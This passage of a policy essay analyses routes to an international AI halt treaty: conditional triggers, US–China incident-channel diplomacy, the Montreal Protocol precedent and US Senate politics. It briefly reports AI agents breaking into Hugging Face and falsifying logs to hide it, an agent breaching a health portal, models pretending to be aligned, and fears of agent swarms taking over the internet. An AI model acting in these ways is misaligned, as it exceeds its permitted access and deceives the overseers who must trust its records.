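7. If a state outside the treaty trains a model above the compute threshold, A and B meet within 14 days and may jointly change the limits. Neither may do so alone.

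Paragraph 5 draws on how the naval powers treated Tokyo's silence. Paragraph 4 sets what happens when the evidence is unclear, and a government could abuse it. If B were behind, its institute could keep claiming to count 45 and stop A's companies for 30 days at a time. B's own companies would also have to stop, which makes this less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

Paragraph 7 is stricter than the naval treaty, which let each party depart from the limits on its own after consulting the others. A nervous government would probably ask for the same freedom. If the other parties agreed, the halt would last only until the first outsider began a large training run.

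The second trigger in the earlier example, serious cross-border damage caused by an AI agent, would need different opening paragraphs. They would have to define the damage, perhaps by deaths or hours without a public service, and require the company to hand over its records of what the agent did. A single threshold would also miss a long run of small intrusions. The Carnegie Endowment essay similarly argues that if-then commitments suit a few large catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many smaller incidents.

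### Racing to the brink

When the Observatory's proposal appeared on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people worried about AI, one reader asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there. The objection has some force, because a conditional treaty permits everything below the trigger. Companies can therefore spend years building the chips, methods and commercial pressure that would make stopping harder.

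In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher, who helped draft the MIRI agreement, defends its early halt by comparing AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver knows that the edge is getting closer but not where it is.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another LessWrong post, adds that we may already have passed some of the warning signs. It describes a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done these things or come close, and companies have carried on. Nobody signed such a commitment in 2020, so this doesn't prove that governments would ignore one. But it does suggest that a trigger that seems alarming in advance can seem ordinary by the time it is met, particularly if its wording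 is as loose as "what looks like deceptive behaviour".

Barten said in the podcast that he supports the people who campaign for a pause, but would find it hard to impose one today even if he had the power, because AI is probably not at a dangerous level yet and there is a big economic reason to continue. The TIME essay also puts all current AI far below the point of losing control. Barten expects that if capabilities grow gradually, the public and experts will become more cautious as they see more capable models. Others who favour conditional pauses argue that stopping later gives safety researchers more advanced models to study, and that a treaty is easier to agree when nobody has to give up something they are already doing.

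This reply depends on gradual progress, as Barten more or less concedes when he calls very fast progress "quite dangerous". In its essay, also posted as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)*, the Observatory argues that governments need rules in place beforehand because a breakthrough could come suddenly. That is a good argument for signing early, but such a breakthrough could also carry a model past the trigger before anyone had tested it.

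### Would earlier or graded triggers be enough?

Part of the objection is about how far AI development could go before a halt takes effect, which can be roughly estimated. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2023 that each year, investment in training the most advanced models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates multiply effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by about 10.5 a year. If a halt takes effect *d* days after a model first reaches the threshold, effective compute can grow in the meantime by a factor of 10.5 to the power *d*/365.

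Under the clause above, the worst case is a model that reaches the halt level just after a quarterly test. The next test is 91 days away, the finding can take another 14 days, and companies then have 7 days to stop.

| Version of the clause | Longest delay | Growth in effective compute during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Halt level only, with quarterly tests | 112 days | 2.1 times |
| Warning level that starts monthly tests | 51 days | 1.4 times |
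| Warning level that also freezes the size of training runs | 51 days | 1.1 times |

The figure in the last row is low because, with the size of runs frozen, only better algorithms can add to effective compute. A warning level therefore removes most of the stopping distance with a fairly small burden. The estimate is probably too optimistic. The growth rates are three years old, and a model near the halt level would by definition be good at AI research, so progress might well be faster by then. The table also assumes that the model passes through the warning level first, but a large jump between two tests could skip it.

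Graded triggers also help if B ignores the freeze at the warning level, because A finds out while the stakes are still fairly low and can respond before anything depends on B obeying a full halt. Existing proposals offer some support for grading. Scholefield and colleagues describe one by Tolga Bilge in which only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train them above 2.5 × 10²⁵. But more levels create more occasions for dispute, and each one is a chance for a government to ask for the next level to be moved.

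Earlier triggers help less with uncertainty about where the danger begins. If it begins at 20 research projects out of 50, neither level in the clause helps, and no calculation of stopping distance will reveal that. The parties can lower the numbers to allow for their ignorance, but each reduction brings the trigger closer to the models that companies have today. A sceptic who would sign a conditional treaty because he expects the trigger never to be reached won't sign one that he expects to stop his companies next year. For a government that agrees with Scher that the danger could begin at any point ahead, a trigger low enough to feel safe would amount to an immediate halt.

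## How far have step-by-step agreements got?

The step-by-step approach avoids the argument about where to set a trigger by leaving the halt out for now. Starting small worked very well for the treaty that protects the ozone layer. On AI, the United States and China have made several announcements and promised each other an alert channel, but as of mid-November 2026 the channel had no start date.

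### Why governments start small

A small deal can help one government judge whether another is sincere about restraining AI. Suppose government A thinks there is an even chance that government B is sincere. A sincere B will keep every small promise, but an insincere B may also keep the easy ones, so A learns more when B keeps a promise that is harder to keep.

| What the deal costs B | Chance that an insincere B complies anyway | A's confidence that B is sincere after one kept deal | After five kept deals |
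|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Very little | 90% | 53% | 63% |
| A fair amount | 50% | 67% | 97% |
| A lot | 20% | 83% | Over 99% |

The chances in the second column are invented, and the rest are calculated from them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. A learns slightly less from five easy deals than from one deal that half of all bluffers would refuse. Even this overstates what A learns from easy deals, because the calculation assumes that an insincere B decides afresh each time. If B keeps small promises so that it can break a large one later, A learns nothing from its good record.

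Small deals also make officials agree on definitions. Officials have to define a "serious incident" before anyone can report one, and a halt treaty would need many of the same definitions.

Officials and scientists also learn to inspect each other. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither ratified it for sixteen years, largely because the US government doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In August and September 1988 each country's scientists took instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The governments signed new inspection rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. The experiment addressed the doubts about measurement that had held up the treaty, though it was not the only reason for the progress, since relations were already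 improving.

The last argument is that success builds trust. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, made this argument about farm trade when President Trump and President Xi met in November, suggesting that both sides may want to begin with something fairly easy (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

A small deal that stalls can do the opposite. The same two governments had promised to cut tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods but still hadn't finished the deal by the November meeting. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, asked in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* how the two could discuss a broader deal if they couldn't deliver this one.

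### How the ozone treaty tightened

The first ozone agreement did not limit any chemicals. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (separate from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties), which committed them to research and to sharing information. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in fridges and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. The parties then tightened the limits twice within about five years. Industrialised countries had to make these cuts, measured against their 1986 levels:

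| Meeting | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | Freeze from mid-1989, 20% cut from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | Freeze from 1992 |
| London, June 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 | 50% cut from 1995, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, 100% from 1996 | 100% cut from 1994 |

Countries that had promised in 1987 to halve CFCs by 1998 instead gave them up in 1996, apart from a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had roughly ten more years. In 2007 the parties used the same method to end HCFCs, which had replaced many CFCs, ten years earlier than planned.

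The method is called adjustment. The protocol requires the parties to review the limits regularly, using assessments by scientific, technical and economic experts. Any party can propose a tighter limit for a chemical the protocol already covers, with six months' notice. The parties try to reach consensus and, if they fail, can decide by a two-thirds vote with some extra conditions. The new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after formal notification. No parliament has to ratify it, because each state accepted the procedure when it joined.

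Adding a new chemical is slower because it takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. At London the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments took effect in March 1991, just over eight months after the meeting, while the amendment took until August 1992. The Kigali Amendment also had to go through the slower procedure. At London the parties also created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, and China and India joined the protocol soon afterwards.

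The adjustments let governments tighten the protocol quickly once they wanted to, but other factors made them want to. The scientific evidence became more alarming. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and companies developed substitutes sooner than many had expected. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

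### Are shallow agreements groundwork or a substitute?

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, questioned how much a record of compliance with treaties proves. Other scholars had noticed that states mostly comply even though hardly anybody punishes violations, and had inferred that enforcement matters less than clear rules, technical help and discussion.

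Downs and his co-authors replied that states tend to sign treaties that ask little of them. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that asks states to do roughly what they had already planned will have excellent compliance and almost no effect. As agreements get deeper, each state gains more by cheating, so the threatened punishment has to grow too. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore very weak evidence that a deep one would hold without enforcement.

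The ozone case fits this argument better than it first appears. The US government estimated that the Montreal Protocol's benefits to Americans would be more than a hundred times its costs, so a 50% cut was not a great sacrifice for the country that pushed hardest for it. Trade restrictions also backed the deal from the start.

Scholars who see shallow deals as groundwork answer that one should judge a treaty by where it leads. *On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, treats regulatory treaties as arrangements that develop over time. The ozone agreements are their natural example, since a convention with no limits led to a complete ban on CFCs. Without the 1985 convention, governments would have started the 1987 talks without a forum or agreed science.

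The climate talks support the case for step-by-step agreements less well. Governments deliberately followed the ozone pattern, with a framework convention in 1992 and then the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, under which industrialised countries promised to cut emissions by about 5% on average. The United States never ratified the protocol and Canada withdrew. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries set their own targets. The groundwork was as good as in the ozone case, but it led to shallower agreements because cutting carbon dioxide cost far more than replacing a family of gases.

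The case for starting small is therefore fairly modest. Early agreements make a deeper one quicker to reach when its cost falls or the danger becomes plain, but they do little to bring about either change. Limits on AI look more like the climate case, since a halt would be very expensive for the leading companies and nobody is selling a substitute for more capable AI.

In a 1998 paper, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suggested a different kind of gradualism, in which a small group of states that want deep cooperation agree on it first, then admit others as they become willing. That is hard to apply to AI, because a halt needs the United States and China from the start, and neither is keen.

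### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The most concrete early step was about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them, and the White House included this in its written summary of the meeting. US and Chinese officials had held one round of AI talks in Geneva that May. Little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

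Trump and Xi took the next step in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to launch talks between their governments on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the plan as a "protocol", meant especially to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the news agency AFP that it might help to discuss chip exports in separate meetings.

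On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Less than a week later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

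*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' official texts. Both give the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, but they differ slightly. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish an AI Dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas MIRI's draft treaty uses it for a system that doesn't exist yet. If the two governments ever turned to a text like MIRI's, they would first have to agree on what the term means.

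*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that on 3 October, a week after both governments had agreed to the channel, Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process and said he thought Beijing would accept it. He said on *The Axios Show* that his talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng had covered AI agents that nobody controls and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks. He thought China had become more worried after Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. This is an American account of Chinese thinking, but if it is right, the incident influenced Beijing more than any earlier meeting had.

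In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, The Straits Times reported. The published remarks contained no start date for the alert channel and no details of how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

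Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI, and that no major military operation should go ahead without a human. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks at length.

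That would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, the promise appeared in no written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. This is a broader idea, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

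The same article discusses what would count as human involvement, which could range from one officer approving a whole operation to a commander confirming every strike. A force that used AI to pick hundreds of targets a day could satisfy the looser reading without changing anything. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

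The G20 summit of large economies will be held in Miami on 14 and 15 December (*US is not inviting IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit*, 2026), and Trump and Xi will probably meet again there. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, the American hosts have narrowed the agenda to subjects such as deregulation and energy, with AI included as a matter of innovation. The two leaders could still discuss the channel in private, though the unfinished tariff deal is likely to take up much of their time.

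The outlook after that is poor. Guo thinks the chances of talks on AI safety have probably shrunk since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. On the day the leaders met in Shenzhen, a new American rule took effect to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centres in other countries. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, told CNA he expects the relationship to become more tit-for-tat once the new US Congress convenes in January.

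The agreements so far are very shallow by the standard Downs and his colleagues use, because none of them visibly requires either government to do something it would otherwise have refused to do. They are easy to keep, so a year of perfect compliance would be worth about as much to A as the top rows of the table above.

### What the incident channel still lacks

A government can warn others only about AI incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. In the interview Brown reported, Bessent said that the US government's reviews of models are voluntary. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but to a state office that has no part in talks with Beijing. A treasury secretary who learned of an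 AI incident from the newspapers could be as late to warn other countries as Soviet officials were after Chernobyl.

The two governments also have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and the experts who spoke to VOA don't agree on one. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

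The two versions would cover very different events. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Triolo's version would probably have required Washington to tell Beijing about this, if intrusions within one country count. Chan's probably would not have, because nothing comparable to a hospital shut down. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither version would cover this cross-border incident, because the portal was outside the United States and China.

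A low threshold for reporting incidents would give officials practice and show them how incidents develop before one becomes a disaster. It would also require each government to tell its main rival, fairly often, how its best models fail. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. That is a reason to set a high threshold, but the channel would then hardly ever be used.

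Finally, the channel needs people to run it, and Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff in either the existing safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that a warning about nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly, so someone must be able to judge within minutes which alerts to send them.

It isn't clear whose staff they would be on the American side. Bessent has led the talks from the Treasury, but the US testing institute is in the Commerce Department. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, is in an open dispute with Bessent over chip exports. Guo says Chinese officials see this dispute and don't know whom they can talk to.

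Other specialists expect little for now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would settle for a first conversation about how each side sees the risks. Sisson expects no breakthrough either, but thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

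### The United Nations and the testing institutes

Two other efforts involve far more countries. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, made up of 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel summarises evidence but does not recommend policies, and its remit excludes military AI. At best it could give negotiators facts that neither side wrote, as the scientific assessments did for ozone. But the ozone assessments fed into a treaty whose members could tighten its limits, whereas the panel reports to the Dialogue, which can only hold discussions.

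The testing institutes have the opposite problem, with useful skills but too few members. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, with Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and others. Members have since run several joint tests of the same models, including tests of AI agents in 2025, partly to learn how much differences in method change the results. A treaty would need this kind of practice, but China is not a member.

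### What the other two approaches could build on

A shelf-ready draft could take two things from this record. If the channel starts working, its definitions and contact points could go straight into a draft on reporting incidents, the kind of agreement that governments finished in months after Chernobyl. The Montreal Protocol offers a model clause for keeping numbers up to date, with regular expert reviews and binding decisions that need no new ratification. MIRI's draft already lets a technical body change its limits, and almost every foreign ministry would be familiar with the Montreal approach.

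A conditional agreement needs more groundwork, but diplomacy has so far provided less of it. The incident channel would help with the trigger based on cross-border damage, because it would give officials a record of earlier alerts and a shared sense of what "serious" means. The trigger based on an AI system that can do AI research needs institutes in both countries that can run the same test and get the same result. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is a step towards this, but officials can exchange documents for years without learning whether their tests agree. The Shenzhen promise will help little with either trigger until somebody defines what a human has to do and how the other side would know it had been done.

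The most useful next step would probably be an AI version of the 1988 experiment, in which an American and a Chinese institute test the same model separately and compare scores. They could start with a model that anyone can download, so that neither side would have to reveal secrets. Bessent describes Chinese open models as 80 to 90 per cent as powerful as American ones, so the test would involve systems that worry both governments. If the scores were far apart, A and B would learn that a capability trigger wasn't ready, before anyone had to stop training because of it.

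## Which approach could governments accept?

The US–China incident channel was easy to accept because neither government has to give up much for it. Both would have to give up a lot to halt AI training, and the three approaches differ in when governments have to face that sacrifice.

### What governments would give up today

Preparing a shelf-ready draft mostly takes officials' time. A ministry with a few lawyers and engineers could write one as detailed as MIRI's. No parliament has to vote and no company has to change its plans. The political risk is greater if governments first settle the main obligations with each other, as Chatham House recommends. A president who has told voters that he will win the AI race may not want anyone to know that his officials are discussing how to stop it.

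A conditional agreement needs a signature and usually a vote in the legislature. The version that Scholefield and colleagues propose also requires companies to let auditors in from the first day. In principle the halt costs nothing until the trigger occurs, but some of the cost would arrive early. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and much of that spending only makes sense if they can keep training larger models. If a signed treaty made a halt in 2028 look likely, investors would value those data centres less in 2027, and companies would lobby against the treaty long before any halt began.

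Step-by-step agreements place small burdens on governments right away, such as staffing a hotline or making an awkward admission that a model misbehaved. Governments will often accept these, partly because they don't have to say anything about a halt.

AI safety advocates have long asked for modest measures for a similar reason. Amodei (2026) explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI looked like another consumer app to most policymakers, so advocates, including his company Anthropic, asked for measures to keep options open, such as transparency laws and chip export controls. He adds that these measures are "not enough".

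### The veil of uncertainty

The main argument for a conditional agreement is that governments find it easier to accept a burden that is uncertain as well as deferred. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that people choosing a long-lasting rule that covers many cases can't predict how it will affect them, so they have less reason to push for a version that favours them. They called this the veil of uncertainty. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which imaginary people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be. But Brennan and Buchanan thought real people could be in something like this position if the rule was general and durable enough.

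The important unknown for states A and B is whose companies will be ahead when the halt starts. Suppose a halt is worth 3 points to each government because it makes a catastrophe less likely. The government whose companies are ahead also loses 10 points of advantage from the halt, and the other gains 10.

| Chance that A is ahead when the halt starts | Expected value of signing for A | Expected value of signing for B |
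|---|---|---|
| 50% | +3 | +3 |
| 65% | 0 | +6 |
| 80% | −3 | +9 |
| 90% | −5 | +11 |

With these invented points, both governments should sign at even odds, but A does better by refusing once it thinks its chance of being ahead is above 65%. The two values always add up to 6, so B could still persuade A to sign by offering something else. In the last row, that offer would have to be worth more than 5 points to A. Reaching such a deal would take the kind of haggling that the veil was supposed to prevent.

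Fear can make a government willing to sign even when it is fairly sure it is ahead. If both governments valued the extra safety at more than 8 points, A would sign even with a 90% chance of being ahead. A conditional agreement becomes harder to sign as the leader gets surer of its lead, and easier as both sides get more frightened. Nobody knows whether certainty or fear will grow faster.

The table is also based on the assumption that a halt hurts the leader, which Beijing seems to doubt. BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development* reports that the research group Omdia believes Beijing sees the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to secure an American advantage. That view makes sense if a halt would mostly stop the follower from catching up. President Trump worries about the reverse, that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. The two views can't both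 be right, but either could lead a government to refuse to sign.

### Why lasting terms are hard to agree

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), by the political scientist James Fearon, points the other way. Fearon divided cooperation into two problems, bargaining over which deal to make and then enforcing it. Other scholars had stressed that states cooperate more readily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats has more to lose. Fearon agreed that this helps with enforcement, but argued that if the terms will last, each side also has more reason to hold out for better ones. He modelled the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which both sides go without a deal until one gives in.

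The longer a treaty lasts, the more a party can gain by holding out for better terms. Suppose one version of a treaty is worth 1 point a year more to A than another. If the treaty lasts a year, A gains 1 point by holding out successfully. If it lasts ten years, and A values each year a tenth less than the year before, A gains about 6.5 points, so it will accept a much longer delay to get the better version.

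Brennan and Buchanan therefore expect a durable rule to be easier to agree, and Fearon expects it to be harder. Who is right depends on how well the parties can tell which terms favour them, and with AI they quite often can. American companies have more advanced chips than Chinese ones, so a cap on training compute would restrict them more. Chinese companies have had to get more out of fewer chips, so a ban on research into better algorithms would probably hurt them more. Neither government knows who will be ahead in 2032, but their negotiators already know which of these limits they prefer.

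Fearon's argument counts most against the conditional agreement, because negotiators would be settling long-lasting terms in calm conditions, when delay seems to do little harm. With a shelf-ready draft, they would do the hard bargaining during a crisis, when every week without a deal harms both sides. That might make them settle sooner, though by then each side would know who was ahead. Step-by-step deals leave them little to fight over, because each deal is small and either side can drop it.

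Negotiators can reduce the problem by making terms expire. Some countries asked to give up nuclear weapons in the 1960s, including Italy, didn't want to do so permanently under an untried treaty. The 1968 non-proliferation treaty was therefore set to run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. A and B could similarly sign for five years. If Fearon is right, though, a short treaty is easier to agree on, but a country that cheats has less to lose.

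### When the trigger looks months away

The veil is much thinner for AI in late 2026 than it would have been five years earlier. Boak's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. In his November essay, he put American companies rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. If both estimates are about right, the trigger could arrive before China catches up, and the United States can be fairly sure that it would be ahead when it had to stop. Trump certainly thinks the United States is ahead now. "We're leading number one," he said in November, as quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

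Estimates like these are uncertain, and Amodei has an interest in how governments see both the danger and the race. A Chinese official could also reasonably think a gap of 6 months might close. But if China expects to catch up and the United States expects to stay ahead, both might refuse to sign. In the table, if two governments each put their own chance of being ahead at 70%, each would expect to lose a point.

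Leading AI companies are less able than countries to predict whom a rule will favour. Freedom Bunker also reports Amodei's view that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so none of them can be sure that it will be ahead when a rule takes effect. This may be one reason several of their chief executives said in September that they favoured slowing down together. Smaller companies know whether a rule would favour them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, complained that rules written around the largest developers would let those developers shut out newcomers.

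A more distant trigger would bring back some of the uncertainty, but governments would then be promising to do nothing until AI was even more capable. Trading across subjects might work better. Washington's obvious offer to Beijing is access to advanced chips, but the US Treasury excluded export controls from its proposal for the incident channel, and Amodei wants the United States to keep them while pursuing coordination with China.

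### What Washington, Beijing and Congress will accept

Trump has become slightly more open to AI guardrails since the summer. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Boak reported. Later that month he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and he and leading technology executives agreed on voluntary safety standards with independent audits. After his party lost both chambers of Congress, he told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, in The Indian Express, reports that he also seemed open to working with Democrats on safeguards.

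In principle, a halt that binds China equally would meet his condition. But in the same interview he said that China has no guardrails, and a president who believes this is unlikely to trust a Chinese promise to stop. His claim is also wrong, or at least far too broad. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, but it does have rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, as Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* notes.

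Beijing has publicly rejected a general slowdown. In September the foreign ministry said it saw no reason for a pause, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ*. It also called Amodei's first essay fearmongering, though The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) shows that the ministry objected largely to his support for chip restrictions. Even so, President Xi called in Shenzhen for China and the United States to coordinate against AI's safety risks, according to the state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

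The most interesting Chinese statement for a conditional agreement came from Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy and opposes slowing down. He said at a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that any restrictions should target systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. He wasn't speaking for the government, and Free Press Journal, which reported his remarks, doesn't suggest that he was proposing a treaty. But a restriction that applies only to systems with a stated dangerous property is close to an if-then commitment, so an American negotiator could reasonably ask Chinese officials whether they agree with him.

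Verification is a bigger obstacle than the condition itself. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. It also thinks the United States has no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. A conditional agreement that both governments could easily sign would therefore have almost no inspections, and neither would have much reason to trust it. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends a smaller first step in which the two governments use their AI dialogue to write guidelines together for handling rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them.

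Democrats won 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 258 of 435 House seats on 3 November and take control of Congress in January. In September, two lawmakers who caucus with them, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist (Common Dreams, 2026). A ban like this imposes costs immediately, and only on American companies.

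On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for a milder law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in detail. Developers of the most capable AI would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government-approved testers would examine models, and officials could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Independent evaluators would have much the same access to a company as its employees. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and a regulator could extend the wait. Officials could also stop training or release if a model reached a certain level of capability without safeguards adequate for that level.

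The last principle works much like a conditional treaty inside one country, because nothing has to stop today but the government gets the power to stop things later. Anthropic has also started small pauses of its own. It waits 14 days before using new models to improve later ones, and it is delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, until January.

Critics doubt both the plan and Anthropic, which wrote it. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked many of the proposals but pointed out that Anthropic had so far lobbied for only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Companies may find it easy to praise strict rules that they don't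 expect Congress to pass. Common Dreams, a progressive outlet that wants tougher laws, reports both criticisms.

A domestic law could still prepare the way for a treaty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with American regulation and then trying to extend it abroad. Any agreement with China would require the United States to have inspectors, reporting rules and legal powers over its companies. A domestic law could create these in advance, and Beijing could see the United States using them. The risk is that once Congress had slowed American companies, it would have less to offer in return for Chinese limits.

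### Two-thirds of the Senate

The US constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. But most American international agreements are executive agreements, which don't need that vote. Congress can approve one by ordinary law, as it did with the 1972 interim missile agreement with the Soviet Union, or the president can make one on his own authority.

| Route | Votes needed | Republican votes if every Democrat agrees | What it can do |
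|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators, if all 100 vote | 11 senators | Bind the country, with further laws where needed |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress | 60 senators to get past a filibuster, and a majority of the House | 4 senators | Bind the country and change domestic law |
| Executive agreement on the president's authority | None | None | Set up a hotline or exchange information, but usually not order companies to stop |
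| Domestic law over a veto | 67 senators and 290 House members | 11 senators and about 31 House members | Stop American companies, but not Chinese ones |

The thresholds come from Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026), a law firm's guide to the election, and the number of Republican votes needed is calculated from the number of Democratic seats. The first three routes all need the president, since Congress can't negotiate with China. Before the election, Trump threatened to "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026), though he has since said he might work with Democrats on healthcare. The commentator Bill O'Reilly told NewsNation he would be surprised if Trump vetoed a law regulating AI, but IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) stresses that this is only O'Reilly's opinion.

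The US Senate has rejected a treaty with deferred effects before. In 1999 it voted 48 to 51 against the nuclear test ban, even though the United States had not tested a weapon since 1992. In 2022 it approved the Kigali Amendment, which phases down HFC gases, by 69 to 27, with support from American manufacturers who expected to sell the replacements. Some AI executives now want restraint, but nobody in their industry stands to profit from a halt as those manufacturers did from the amendment.

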